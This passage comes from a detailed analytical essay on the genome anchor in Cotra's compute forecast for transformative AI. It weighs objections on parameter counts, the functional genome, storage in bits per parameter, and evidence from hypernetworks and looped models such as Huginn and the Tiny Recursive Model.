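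Her next objection is that somebody would probably have done this already if it were easy. A system that got impressive results in language, games or image recognition with so few parameters for so much computation, while still needing only a small number of examples per parameter, would have saved researchers a lot on training. Since they had not built one, they would first have to work out how the genome codes for the growth of a brain and imitate it, or find something equally effective without understanding the biology.

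This argument is good evidence that a compact design was not easy to achieve in 2020, but weaker evidence about what a determined effort could have produced in the following five years. Most research groups at the time were getting steady improvements by making ordinary networks bigger, so they had less reason to risk trying an unfamiliar design.

The remaining objection concerns training. Suppose researchers could turn 7.5e8 numbers into a model that runs on 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, and some setting of those numbers would be transformative. Cotra saw very little evidence that gradient descent could find that setting. The path to it from a random start might be more winding than in an ordinary network. Developers might have to train the model for much longer to get the performance they wanted, or might be unable to use gradients at all. Each of these problems would probably make data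 requirements grow faster with parameter count than they do in ordinary networks.

This seems the most damaging of the three, because efficient training separates the genome anchor from the evolution anchor, which requires far more compute. As Epoch AI notes, the genome anchor assumes that gradients let researchers search much more efficiently than evolution did. Natural selection had no gradients, and variations spread when they left more descendants. If developers of a compact model also had to search without gradients, the low parameter count might not save much compute. The estimate also uses a scaling law from ordinary networks, and in 2020 nobody had trained a genome-like model that could show whether the law applies.

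These objections don't apply to the training-mix reading, which relies on familiar networks and training. Cotra finds it more compelling for that reason, and she cites OpenAI Five, a program that plays the team game Dota, as a system that seems to have worked in roughly this way. It beat strong human players after training with a horizon of only about two minutes, although a game takes around 20. Its fast combat was so good that a mediocre grasp of overall strategy was enough to win. Perhaps only a small part of the network dealt with strategy and so needed long examples.

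Even so, she did not think the genome was a much better guide to the long-horizon share than the alternatives. She gave the genome anchor a weight of 10% and the three neural network variants a combined weight of 65%.

### The mouse test

Part of Cotra's remaining doubt comes from a calculation about mice, which is relevant to both readings. She asks how much it would cost to train a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. If this would be cheap under the genome anchor hypothesis, somebody should have done it by 2020.

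She first estimates what an ordinary network would need for the task. People take several hours to learn a new game well, so she sets the horizon at one subjective hour, or 3,600 seconds. She bases the model's size on the mouse because there is solid evidence that mice can learn complex behaviours, while the evidence for smaller animals is more ambiguous. A mouse's brain has 1e12 synapses and performs about 1e12 FLOP per second, by the same reasoning that gives 1e15 for a human. Mice evolved to survive, not to learn games, so a smaller network trained specifically for learning might be enough. She settles on a model about a tenth as powerful as a mouse's brain, with 1e11 FLOP per subjective second and 3e9 parameters.

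According to her scaling law, a network with P parameters needs about 1,700 × P^0.8 examples, or about 6.5e10 for 3e9 parameters. Training would take about 2e25 FLOP in total. (The formula printed in her report uses 1e11 as the parameter count, but the printed total matches 3e9.) At 1e17 FLOP per dollar, this would cost about $200 million. She finds it unsurprising that nobody had spent so much on a result with little commercial value.

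For the genome anchor, she assumes that the main cost is training as many parameters as the mouse genome has bytes, which is again 7.5e8. She allows one hour-long example per parameter:

1e11 FLOP per subjective second × 3,600 seconds × 7.5e8 examples = 2.7e23 FLOP

She prices this at $2.25 million, although at 1e17 FLOP per dollar it would be $2.7 million. Several companies could easily have paid that. Yet as far as she knew, nobody had a model that could learn a complex new skill, such as a game, within several subjective minutes, despite various attempts. She calls the lack of such models "substantial evidence against this hypothesis". GPT-3 could pick up some tasks from a few examples in its input, but a person could do most of these in under a minute from the description alone.

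The inference is weaker than it looks, because the two cost estimates assume different amounts of data. The ordinary network is trained on about 22 examples per parameter and the genome version on one. Of the roughly ninetyfold difference in cost, a factor of 4 comes from having fewer parameters and a factor of 22 from using fewer examples per parameter. But elsewhere in her report, Cotra applies the same scaling law to both hypotheses. If that law also applies here, 7.5e8 parameters need about 2.1e10 examples, and the cost rises to almost $80 million.

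| | Parameters | Hour-long examples | FLOP | Cost at 1e17 FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 3e9 | 6.5e10 | 2e25 | about $200 million |
| Genome anchor, one example per parameter | 7.5e8 | 7.5e8 | 2.7e23 | about $2.7 million |
| Genome anchor, same scaling law | 7.5e8 | 2.1e10 | 8e24 | about $80 million |

A training cost of $80 million would explain the missing result almost as well as one of $200 million. AlphaStar, which Cotra treats as the most computationally intensive training run of 2019, used about 1e23 FLOP and cost around $1 million. The $80 million run would have been about 80 times larger, and even her cheap version would have needed nearly three times as much computation as AlphaStar. She also calls 1e17 FLOP per dollar optimistic for 2020 and definitely too optimistic for earlier years, when most of the attempts she had in mind would have taken place.

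However, the missing ability is learning a game in several minutes, while the calculation is based on hour-long examples. With five-minute examples, the computation and cost in each row of the table would fall by a factor of 12, and the genome version would cost about $6 million even under the full scaling law. But the ordinary network would then cost less than $20 million, so the lack of results would start to count against the neural network hypothesis as well.

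The test is also hard to apply to the compact-model reading, because nobody in 2020 had a genome-like architecture to train. The lack of results might reflect only that missing architecture, which the earlier objections already cover. For the training-mix reading, researchers could have run an experiment with an ordinary network and a suitable collection of games, so the lack of one is somewhat stronger evidence. As of July 2020, the mouse test was modest evidence against the genome anchor. The case against the compact-model reading depends mainly on the unfamiliar architecture and doubts about training it.

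### The assumptions side by side

The table separates the two readings of the genome anchor because only the compact-model reading implies a small model. The parameter count for the training-mix reading assumes the usual ratio of computation to parameters.

| | Neural network hypothesis | Genome anchor: compact model | Genome anchor: training mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running cost (FLOP per subjective second) | about 1e16 | about 1e16 | about 1e16 |
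| Parameters in the model | about 3e14 | about 7.5e8 | about 3e14, of which about 7.5e8 need long-horizon training |
| Operations per parameter per subjective second | about 30 | about 13 million | about 30 |
| Effective horizon | 1 second to 32 years, in three variants | about 1 to 32 years | about 1 to 32 years for a small share of examples, much less for the rest |
| What researchers must do | scale up familiar architectures | invent an architecture in which few parameters direct a very large computation, and a way to train it | scale up familiar architectures and find the right mixture of short and long training tasks |

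## Does the genome correspond to a trained model or to its learning algorithm?

Cotra's genome anchor treats evolution as a training run and the genome as the parameters it produced. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected to this in comments on her draft and then developed the objection in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. He thinks the genome corresponds to the code that trains a model, and an adult's synapses correspond to the model's parameters. If he is right, the size of the genome doesn't indicate how many parameters transformative AI would need.

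### Two ways to match evolution with machine learning

When engineers train a program to play Pac-Man, an outer algorithm, such as gradient descent, adjusts an inner algorithm, which takes the screen as input and selects moves. Evolution has a similar structure, since natural selection changes genomes, which produce brains that see and act. This makes it natural to match the genome with the trained parameters, as Cotra does.

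But a brain also learns after birth, so biology has three levels: selection among genomes, learning within a lifetime, and adult behaviour. Machine learning usually has three as well, because engineers write the code, the code trains a model, and the model runs. Byrnes matches the levels in order, so selection among genomes corresponds to engineers writing the code.

| | Cotra's genome anchor | Byrnes's mapping |
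|---|---|---|
| Evolution | the training run | the engineers' work on the code |
| Genome | the trained parameters | the architecture, learning rule and hyperparameters |
| One human lifetime | one long training example | the whole training run |
| Adult synapses | what the model remembers while it runs | the trained parameters |
| Parameters implied | about 7.5e8 | about 1e14 to 1e15 |

Hyperparameters are settings, such as the number of layers, that engineers choose before training sets the parameters.

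Cotra's mapping does allow for learning within a lifetime. Each training example lasts years so that the model can learn during it. The parameters stay fixed in that time, however, so the model has to store what it learns elsewhere. A recurrent network could do this by carrying a set of numbers forward from each step to the next. Byrnes doubted this reading because recurrent networks usually have more parameters than numbers carried forward. A model with 7.5e8 parameters and one stored number for each synapse would have more stored numbers than parameters.

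Under Byrnes's mapping, a model has roughly as many parameters as the brain has synapses, which is also the neural network hypothesis's estimate. The genome's size indicates only how long the training code might be. Evolution then resembles the trial and error by which engineers choose hyperparameters, and Byrnes guesses that 10 to 100 full training runs would be enough. He says he has no particular basis for that number, but notes that developers of the largest models can't afford many attempts and rely on smaller studies instead.

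He does not endorse the rest of the neural network hypothesis. In *Brain inspired AGI and the lifetime anchor*, he assumes for the sake of argument, though he doesn't fully believe it, that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm very different from today's neural networks, and that people will eventually work out how it operates. He sees no reason why such an algorithm would follow the same scaling laws for model size and data. If these assumptions are true, a transformative model could have as many parameters as Cotra's ordinary network and still need far less experience.

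### Would engineers or a search design the learning algorithm?

Byrnes argues mainly from how engineers work. The Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds, but they did not run an automated search over many generations of body plans. People also wrote today's learning algorithms, apart from some adjustable settings, and Byrnes expects them to write the learning algorithm of a human-level AI the same way.

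Byrnes also expects this pattern to continue because automated search works best for algorithms that take little compute to run, so that it can test them millions of times, and that are too complicated for people to write. Image classifiers fit this description. Learning algorithms don't, because a single run can occupy a supercomputer for weeks and the principles behind them are fairly simple (for example, that patterns tend to recur). Byrnes points out that people can learn rocket engineering, although nothing quite like it existed when their brains evolved. This suggests that human learning relies on general principles rather than many special cases.

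Cotra expects nearly the opposite, that a slow training process would have to discover an algorithm that learns as efficiently as a human. Byrnes replies that research on learning to learn mostly involves adjusting settings inside algorithms people designed. This is true even of AlphaStar, whose learning algorithm had many components.

The history he cites is good evidence about existing algorithms but weaker evidence about an algorithm that learns as well as a person, because nobody had written one. GPT-3 complicates his argument, since gradient descent gave it some ability to learn from examples in its input. He accepts that people could call the trained model a learning algorithm, but he doubts it is the right kind for general intelligence.

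GPT-3 is not evidence for a small parameter count either, because its parameters store facts about the world along with whatever ability to learn it has acquired. Even if Cotra is right that training has to discover the learning algorithm, the resulting model could still need far more parameters than the genome has bytes.

### Inborn instincts

Byrnes thinks the right mapping lies between these two, but much closer to the synapse mapping. A strict genome mapping leaves out what people learn, while a strict synapse mapping leaves out instincts, which evolution supplied directly, as if someone had set some of a model's parameters before training.

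Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes a division of the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem, which includes the neocortex and the cerebellum, starts out a bit like an untrained network. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate reflexes and produces the reward signals that determine what the rest of the brain learns. For example, the superior colliculus responds to faces and threats before the cortex has learned what a face is. Squirrels and humans have similar learning subsystems, but a young squirrel's steering subsystem draws its attention to acorns.

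Some evidence supports this division. Fei Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if much of the genome's information about the brain concerns instincts, while the cortex needs only a general scaffold and a learning rule. Asterisk cautions that the details of the theory are far from validated.

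Instincts make almost no difference to the parameter count. Even if every byte of the genome encoded instincts and needed its own parameter, this would add 7.5e8 parameters to about 3e14, an increase of 0.00025%. Instincts may matter much more than their size suggests, because they steer everything else the brain learns. But a transformative model could do without many of them, because it doesn't need to regulate a heart rate or fear spiders, and its developers can write their own reward signals.

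### The genome as a limit on complexity

In *Biological bounds on requirements for human-level AI*, AI governance researcher Zach Stein-Perlman treats the genome's size as an upper bound on the complexity of the human learning algorithm, because a genome of about 750 megabytes is enough to specify whatever procedure people use to learn. Training a human-level model should then take no more compute than finding some algorithm of that complexity or less and running it for a lifetime. He considers the compute for the lifetime run relatively trivial.

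However, the bound reveals "almost nothing about the difficulty of finding such algorithms", as he puts it. A password may take only 32 bytes to store and still be impossible to guess. The genome is 6 billion bits long, and there are 2 to the power of 6 billion strings of that length. Evolution found a working one by improving animals that already functioned, and engineers might find another through insight and experiment, but we can't tell from the genome's length how much work either search takes.

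Stein-Perlman writes that Cotra's version, with one parameter per byte, "makes no sense to me". He does not explain why, but his own version suggests a reason. The bound applies to the learning algorithm, while a parameter count usually describes the trained model. An adult brain is the result of that algorithm and decades of experience, and the genome places no comparable limit on what experience adds.

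A limit on complexity also does nothing to ease Cotra's own doubt about whether gradient descent could find genome-like parameters.

### Does the cell add information that the genome lacks?

A different objection is that Cotra and Stein-Perlman both undercount the information needed to build a brain, because some of it might lie outside the genome. DNA works only inside a cell with the right machinery, and a human embryo also needs a womb. Even with the complete DNA of a small dinosaur, scientists probably couldn't grow one by using an ostrich as a surrogate mother.

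Byrnes replies that the genome specifies this machinery too. Genes contain instructions for the proteins that read DNA and for the body of the mother who carries the child. He thinks the epigenome, the chemical marks on DNA that cells also pass on, contains much less design information than the genome, though he invites correction.

The reply is slightly circular, because a genome can direct the building of a cell only if a cell already exists to read it. Programmers face the same problem with a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run. They can write a compiler in its own language, but they need a working compiler to get started. The source code may still contain nearly all of the design.

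The estimate depends on how much information the starting cell provides beyond the genome. Suppose aliens wanted to grow a human, and someone had to send them the necessary information in as few bytes as possible. They would need the genome, plus instructions for making a first cell and a substitute womb. One guess is that these instructions would take up no more than a few hundred megabytes, which would raise the total by less than a factor of two, but nobody has measured this.

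Another reason to think the womb contributes little information is that it has no obvious way to convey which brain regions should connect to which. Infants born very early can also turn out neurologically normal, so at least the last 10 to 15 weeks of pregnancy do not seem to supply anything essential. The fact that one type of womb can produce the full range of human genetic variation is weaker evidence, because the womb could supply a large amount of information that is the same for everybody.

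The objection is more serious for anyone trying to build a compact model. The genome's 750 megabytes come with a cell that turns them into a brain. Engineers with 7.5e8 trained parameters would have to invent an equivalent of that cell, and the parameter count would not include its complexity.

### How much of the genome matters?

Cotra's figure counts every base pair, although many of them may do nothing useful. By the same rule, a lungfish-like model would have 45 billion parameters, because the lungfish genome is 60 times the size of the human one. Estimates of the functional share vary widely, mainly because researchers define "functional" differently. The ENCODE project, which mapped biochemical activity across the genome, arrived at 80% by counting any region that showed at least one of several kinds of activity, such as producing RNA or binding certain proteins. Evolutionary biologists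 usually ask whether natural selection removes mutations from a region, which is a sign that changes there do harm. According to *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*, studies that use this test put the share at 3% to 15%.

The evolutionary test is better here because the genome anchor is supposed to measure what evolution learned, and a stretch of DNA can be chemically active without affecting the organism.

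*8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* looks at DNA insertions and deletions, which selection tends to remove from functional regions. These regions come and go over evolutionary time, so two distantly related species share fewer of them than two close relatives do. The study models this decline and extrapolates back to zero separation to estimate how much of the human genome is functional today. Its estimate is 8.2%, or 253 million base pairs, with a 95% confidence interval of 7.1% to 9.2%.

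| What counts | Share of the genome | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Every base pair | 100% | 7.5e8 |
| Any biochemical activity (ENCODE) | 80% | 6e8 |
| Evolutionary estimates, full range | 3% to 15% | 2.3e7 to 1.1e8 |
| Selection against insertions and deletions | 8.2% | 6.3e7 |
| Protein-coding sequence | about 1% | 7.5e6 |

At one parameter per byte, the 8.2% estimate would reduce the genome anchor from 750 million parameters to about 63 million.

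None of these shares is specific to the brain. Some functional DNA is for bones, livers and immune systems, but many genes are active in several organs, so the genome can't be divided cleanly between organs. *Inferring Selective Constraint from Population Genomic Data Suggests Recent Regulatory Turnover* reports signs that some DNA that regulates genes in the human brain gained or lost its function recently. Comparisons between distant species could miss such regions.

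Most of the instructions for building a human brain are presumably in the DNA that humans share with chimpanzees. Counting only the 1.2% or so of the genome that the two species do not share, about 9 megabytes, would measure the difference between them and leave out most of those instructions.

Compression also shrinks the figure, because much of the genome is repetitive and a computer can store a repeated passage once with a note of where it recurs. However, a compressed file still includes any non-repetitive DNA that has no function, so its size doesn't measure how much of the genome is relevant.

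### How much information does a parameter hold?

Cotra's convention also treats one parameter as equivalent to one byte, or 8 bits. If the genome represents what evolution learned, it makes more sense to ask how many parameters a trained network needs to store that much information.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many bits of factual knowledge a language model stores per parameter. They trained models of many sizes on randomly generated biographies of invented people, so they knew exactly how many bits of information the facts contained. Models that had seen each fact about 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, storing the genome's 6e9 bits would take 3e9 parameters, four times Cotra's figure.

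The result depends on the training. With 100 exposures to each fact, the models stored about 1 bit per parameter. When the researchers also made seven-eighths of the training text useless, capacity for the useful facts fell by a further factor of 20, to around 0.05 bits per parameter. At that rate, storing the genome would take 1.2e11 parameters. Reducing each parameter to 8 bits after training caused no loss, but reducing it to 4 bits lowered capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

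In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random sequences, which can only be memorized. Models in the GPT family stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) studies adapters, small sets of new parameters that developers add to an existing model and train separately. An adapter on a 1.5-billion-parameter model stored 2.00 bits per parameter, and its true capacity may be higher. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) measured only 0.785 bits per parameter in small two-layer networks that had to memorise random labels.

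*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* seems at first to contradict this. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) searched for the smallest network that could memorise a given set of random facts. Part of each network was an embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for each word or name in the model's vocabulary. The rest of the network grew much more slowly than the number of facts, and had only 4,617 parameters for the largest set, which contained 49,920 facts.

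If those 4,617 parameters stored all the facts, each would have to hold about 150 bits, more than a 16-bit or 32-bit number can hold. Most of the information must be in the embedding table, which contained 99% of the parameters. When Basareh and colleagues counted every parameter, they got 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for the six largest sets, with signs of levelling off. This is very close to the result from the invented biographies.

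The table converts each measurement into a parameter count, first for the whole genome and then for the 8.2% under selection.

| What the network stored | Bits per parameter | Parameters for the whole genome | Parameters for 8.2% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's convention | 8 | 7.5e8 | 6.3e7 |
| Random sequences | 3.6 | 1.7e9 | 1.4e8 |
| Random facts, all parameters counted | 2.04 to 2.19 | 2.7e9 to 2.9e9 | 2.3e8 to 2.5e8 |
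| Invented biographies, 1,000 exposures | 2 | 3e9 | 2.5e8 |
| Random sequences, in an adapter | at least 2 | at most 3e9 | at most 2.5e8 |
| Invented biographies, 100 exposures | 1 | 6e9 | 5.1e8 |
| Random labels | 0.785 | 7.6e9 | 6.4e8 |

About 2 bits per parameter is a reasonable central choice, and it is the lower end of the 2 to 4 bits that *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives for this literature. With the 8.2% estimate of the genome's functional share, it implies about 250 million parameters, a third of Cotra's number. The two corrections partly cancel, because the functional share divides her figure by 12 and the storage rate multiplies it by 4. Every value in the table is within her range of three orders of magnitude on either side of 7.5e8.

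These measurements concern recall of random data, whereas a genome is more like a set of rules. Networks can sometimes learn rules in less space than memorising the examples would take. Song and Ye found that the smallest networks able to master a type of modular arithmetic were slightly smaller than the size they estimated was needed to memorise the training answers. The conversion also matters only under Cotra's mapping. If the genome corresponds to training code, as Byrnes argues, its bits never have to fit into parameters.

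By the same rough arithmetic, a person who retained 6 bits per second would have learned as much by age 32 as the whole genome can store. That rate seems plausible, and it supports Byrnes's point that an adult knows things the genome could not contain. But a model with 3e14 parameters could store about 6e14 bits, and a person would have to retain 600,000 bits per second to learn that much in the same time. Reading at four words per second provides only about 200 bits per second, even without compression. The senses take in much more, though people probably forget most of it. A transformative model might need hundreds of trillions of parameters for its computation, but it is unlikely to need that many just to store what a person learns.

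## Can a few parameters direct a very large computation?

A model that doesn't need 3e14 parameters to store its knowledge might need far fewer, provided each one controls more computation. The compact-model reading of the genome anchor is an extreme case. It assumes a model with 7.5e8 parameters, each controlling about 13 million operations per subjective second, whereas a parameter in an ordinary network accounts for 1 to 100 operations per forward pass. Cotra called such a design "certainly possible in theory" but doubted that researchers could soon build one or train it with gradients.

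Researchers have tried two ways to get a high ratio of computation to parameters. Some train a small network to generate the parameters of a large one, and others pass the data through the same parameters many times.

### Generating a large network from a small one

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) call the mismatch between the small genome and the brain's many connections the "genomic bottleneck". They imitated it with a pair of artificial networks.

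The large network does a task, such as recognising handwritten digits. Each of its neurons has a unique binary label. The small network takes the labels of two neurons as input and outputs the weight of the connection between them, so running it once for every pair sets all the weights in the large network. Because the small network has far fewer parameters than the large one has connections, it has to encode rules that many connections share.

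The researchers train the large network briefly on its task, then train the small network to predict the resulting weights. They replace the large network's weights with those predictions and start again. For digits, they ran this cycle 500 times.

The large digit network has 636,010 parameters and gets about 98% of digits right after ordinary training. A small network with 1,973 parameters, 322 times fewer, generated a version of the large network that got 94% right with no further training. A version generated by a network with only 613 parameters got 79% right, compared with 10% for guessing. On colour photographs of ten kinds of object, a network generated from 92 times fewer parameters got 76% right, compared with 89% for full training.

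The highest compression, roughly 3,500-fold, came from the video game BeamRider. The generated network played almost as well as a trained one when about 900 parameters replaced 3.3 million. This is a weaker test than the digit task, because ordinary training only doubled the score of a random network.

At two operations per weight, each of the 1,973 parameters in the digit experiment accounts for about 640 operations per picture. For BeamRider, each parameter accounts for at least 7,000 operations per frame. At ten frames a second, that would be 70,000 operations per parameter per second, almost 200 times lower than the genome anchor's ratio. Compressing 3e14 parameters to 7.5e8 would be a 400,000-fold reduction.

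Larger networks might compress better. A 10-bit label can distinguish 1,024 neurons, and each extra bit doubles that number, so 37 bits are enough for the 100 billion neurons in a brain. The small network's minimum size therefore grows only with the logarithm of the large network's. But this is only the minimum for giving every neuron its own label, and it doesn't show that a network so small could generate anything useful at that scale.

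The generated networks also learned no better than networks that began with random weights. On the photographs, they started with a higher score but then improved along the same curve. That head start is not enough to support the genome anchor, because Cotra's reason for long horizons is that training has to discover an efficient way of learning.

Compression showed some signs of improving learning on related tasks. When the researchers generated only the first layer from the photograph experiment and moved it to a network for reading house numbers, that network reached 50% accuracy in 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 when they copied the original layer directly. A simulated running animal also adapted faster to stronger gravity when it started from a compressed network, though that network was compressed only 4.9-fold. But the digit network learned to classify pictures of clothing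 slightly more slowly than a network with a random start.

Once the large digit network is trained further, all 636,010 of its weights become learned parameters, and the figure of 1,973 applies only to its starting point. This fits Byrnes's view that the genome sets up learning but doesn't contain what is learned.

Gradient descent worked in these experiments, but the researchers did not use it to search over the small network alone. In every round they first trained the large network directly, with all its weights free to change. They acknowledge that this is biologically unrealistic, since what an animal learns doesn't rewrite its genes. The method also didn't save data. Its 500 rounds used 10,000 pictures each, or about 83 passes through the training set in total, while the large network needs about 20 when trained normally. The experiments weren't meant to save data, but they don't support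 the assumption in Cotra's estimate that a model with fewer parameters needs fewer examples.

The underlying technique is the hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021) traces the idea through Stanley and colleagues in 2009 and Ha and colleagues in 2016. According to Shuvaev and colleagues, the 2016 version still stores a list of numbers for each neuron, so its size grows in proportion to the number of neurons. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) used a hypernetwork to generate recurrent networks, which coped better than directly trained ones as the tasks became more complex. However, it tested only two narrow tasks, one of which was parity, determining whether a count is odd or even.

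### Running a language model in a loop

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) applied looping to a much larger model in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. Their language model, Huginn, runs some of its layers repeatedly before it produces each token. Its first layers turn the text into an internal state, a long list of numbers for each token. A block of four layers then updates this state many times, and the last layers turn the result into a prediction. On each repetition, the block receives both the original input and its own previous output. The number of repetitions varied randomly during training and averaged 32.

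Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters, of which 1.5 billion are in the repeated block. At 32 repetitions, it does about as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary model with 50 billion parameters. That is about 29 operations per parameter for each token, compared with 2 for a standard transformer. At three or four tokens per subjective second, Huginn does about 100 operations per parameter per subjective second, which is still inside Cotra's range for ordinary networks. To reach 13 million per subjective second, a model would have to use every parameter about 2 million times per token.

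The repetitions helped. Huginn solved up to 42% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, when it used 32 repetitions, but solved none of them when it used only one. Among ordinary models, the 12-billion-parameter Pythia solved under 5% and the first 7-billion-parameter OLMo solved 7%. A later OLMo model of the same size, trained on five times as much text as Huginn, solved 66%.

Geiping and colleagues also trained a version of Huginn that ran the block only once. After training on the same amount of text, this version solved about 2% of the maths problems. Huginn solved about 10%, but it did roughly 14 times as much arithmetic per token. The comparison shows that repeating the block makes good use of extra computation, but a model with more parameters might have used it better.

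Huginn did worse on questions that required stored facts. Repetition gives the model more chances to work with information, but doesn't increase how much it can store. Huginn scored 31% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge on which guessing gives 25%, while the later OLMo model scored 61%. On a set of elementary science questions, supplying a relevant fact with each question raised Huginn's score by 11 points and the later OLMo model's by 7.

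### Tiny recursive models

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) described in *Less is More*, repeats its computation far more times but can do far less. It is a two-layer network with 5 to 7 million parameters that solves puzzles on a grid. It keeps a current answer and a separate list of intermediate results. It updates the intermediate results six times and then the answer once, and does this three times. It runs that whole procedure 16 times, so it uses the network 7 × 3 × 16 = 336 times. This takes about 670 operations per parameter for each cell of the grid.

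After training on 1,000 very hard Sudokus, with many shuffled copies of each, TRM solved 87.4% of new ones, while DeepSeek R1, a language model with 671 billion parameters, solved none.

Jolicoeur-Martineau also tested TRM on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees two or three examples of how to transform a coloured grid and must apply the same transformation to a new one. TRM got 44.6% on the first version of the test and 7.8% on the harder second version, compared with 15.8% and 1.3% for DeepSeek R1 and 37.0% and 4.9% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the competition's technical report, lists TRM as the winner of the first prize for papers. But Grok 4, which Jolicoeur-Martineau lists at 1.7 trillion parameters, had already reached 66.7% and 16.0%, and the best large models have since come close to full marks on the first version.

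TRM's successors have improved more slowly. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, simplified the design and reached 50.0% and 8.3% with a network of the same kind. They cite 53.8% and 16.0% for the Universal Reasoning Model, which has twice as many layers and was trained for twice as long.

The figure of 7 million parameters excludes most of what TRM learned for ARC. It omits a table with 512 learned numbers for every puzzle and every altered copy of a puzzle. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) puts this table at more than 500 million parameters. TRM needs the table to solve the puzzles. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) reports that a trained copy of TRM fell from 40% accuracy to zero when it was given the wrong table entry for each puzzle.

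With the table included, TRM performs only about 9 operations per parameter for each cell, well within the ordinary range. A smaller table may be possible. *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning* (2026) reduced a similar model's table from 449 million parameters to 30 million, which is still about twice the size of the rest of that model. Sudoku needs no such table, so the ratio of 670 still applies to it.

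The ratio for ARC also depends on how one counts voting. The usual procedure is to make 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle, for example by rotating the grid or swapping colours, solve them all and take the most common answer. For a full grid of 30 by 30 cells, this takes about 600 million operations per parameter. If a person would take a minute to solve the puzzle, that is 10 million per subjective second, close to the genome anchor's figure.

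But anyone can raise this ratio by running an ordinary model a thousand times. Roye-Azar and colleagues found that voting raised accuracy from 29% to 40%, a modest gain for a thousand times the computation. They also checked TRM's answers after each round of updates. Accuracy was 38.3% after the first round and 40.5% after the last, so the later rounds added little at test time, although they may have helped during training. A genome-like model's extra operations would have to be roughly as useful as a brain's.

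Extra rounds of computation help more on Sudoku. Glass and colleagues' model solved 85% of the puzzles after 8 rounds, 91% after 16 and 97% after 64. They also describe a rival design that used its network up to 35,000 times per puzzle, or about 70,000 operations per parameter for each cell, and reportedly solved 94%. When another group retrained this design on the same puzzles, it solved well under 94%.

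The table compares these ratios per pass, where a pass covers one picture or video frame, one token, or one complete answer for a grid cell. The last row assumes ten passes per second, the top of Cotra's range. Fewer passes per second would raise the required ratio.

| System | Learned parameters | Operations per parameter per pass | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | any number | 1 to 100 | narrow or broad |
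| Huginn, 32 repetitions | 3.5e9 | about 29 | general text |
| Generated digit network | 1,973 | about 640 | reading digits |
| Generated BeamRider network | about 900 | at least 7,000 | one video game |
| TRM on Sudoku | 5e6 | about 670 | one kind of puzzle |
| TRM on ARC, with its table | about 5e8 | about 9 | grid puzzles |
| Compact genome model | 7.5e8 | about 1.3 million | transformative |

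The only broadly capable system in the table has a ratio in the ordinary range. The higher ratios all come from narrow tasks, and a shortage of data may partly explain why small networks do well on them. Jolicoeur-Martineau found that doubling TRM's layers, while keeping computation about the same, lowered its Sudoku score from 87.4% to 79.5%. Mixture-of-experts layers, which add parameters with little extra computation, made the score much worse. Larger networks probably memorise the 1,000 training puzzles instead of learning to solve them. There is much less reason to keep a language model small when it is trained on trillions of words.

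### How much a repetition is worth

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured how well repetition substitutes for parameters in language models. They trained 116 models in which a shared block ran once, twice, four times or eight times. When the block ran more often they gave it fewer layers, so that models of the same width did about the same arithmetic per token. The results fit this formula, where r is the number of repetitions:

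effective parameters = parameters used once + r^0.46 × parameters in the repeated block

If the exponent were 1, running one block four times would be as good as having four different blocks, and if it were 0, repetition would add nothing. At 0.46, running a block four times is worth about 1.9 different blocks, and running it eight times is worth about 2.6. One looped model with 410 million parameters did as well as an ordinary model with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as an ordinary model with a billion.

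Nobody has tested the formula beyond eight repetitions, but if it held for 2 million, a block repeated that many times would be worth about 800 unrepeated blocks. Even if all 7.5e8 parameters were in the loop, the model would only match an ordinary one with about 6e11 parameters, 500 times fewer than the neural network hypothesis implies.

That calculation may underestimate looped models. The formula measures how well a model predicts text, which depends heavily on stored facts. Schwethelm and colleagues cite comparisons at equal computation in which looped models did worse than ordinary ones at prediction and recall but matched or beat them on reasoning tests. A better design can also raise the exponent, which rose to 0.65 when Schwethelm and colleagues gave the model several parallel channels for carrying information between repetitions.

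Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, report more encouraging results. Their looped model with 1.3 billion parameters reached up to 87.5% of the quality of an ordinary model twice its size, and the best number of repetitions in training grew with the computation available. Adding repetitions after training helped less and less, until quality levelled off. Repetitions also have to run one after another, and *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) reports that both the delay and the memory needed for intermediate results grow with the number of loops.

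### Training through many repetitions

Gradient descent worked in all of these looped models, but only by tracing a few repetitions at a time. Calculating exactly how a shared parameter affected the answer requires tracing its influence back through every repetition, using the intermediate results from each one. Huginn's developers traced only the last 8 repetitions. TRM's training compares the answer with the correct one after each round of 21 uses, and traces 7 of them. This happens up to 16 times per puzzle, though training moves on sooner if the network predicts that its answer is already right. Doubling the number of updates between answers used up the available memory.

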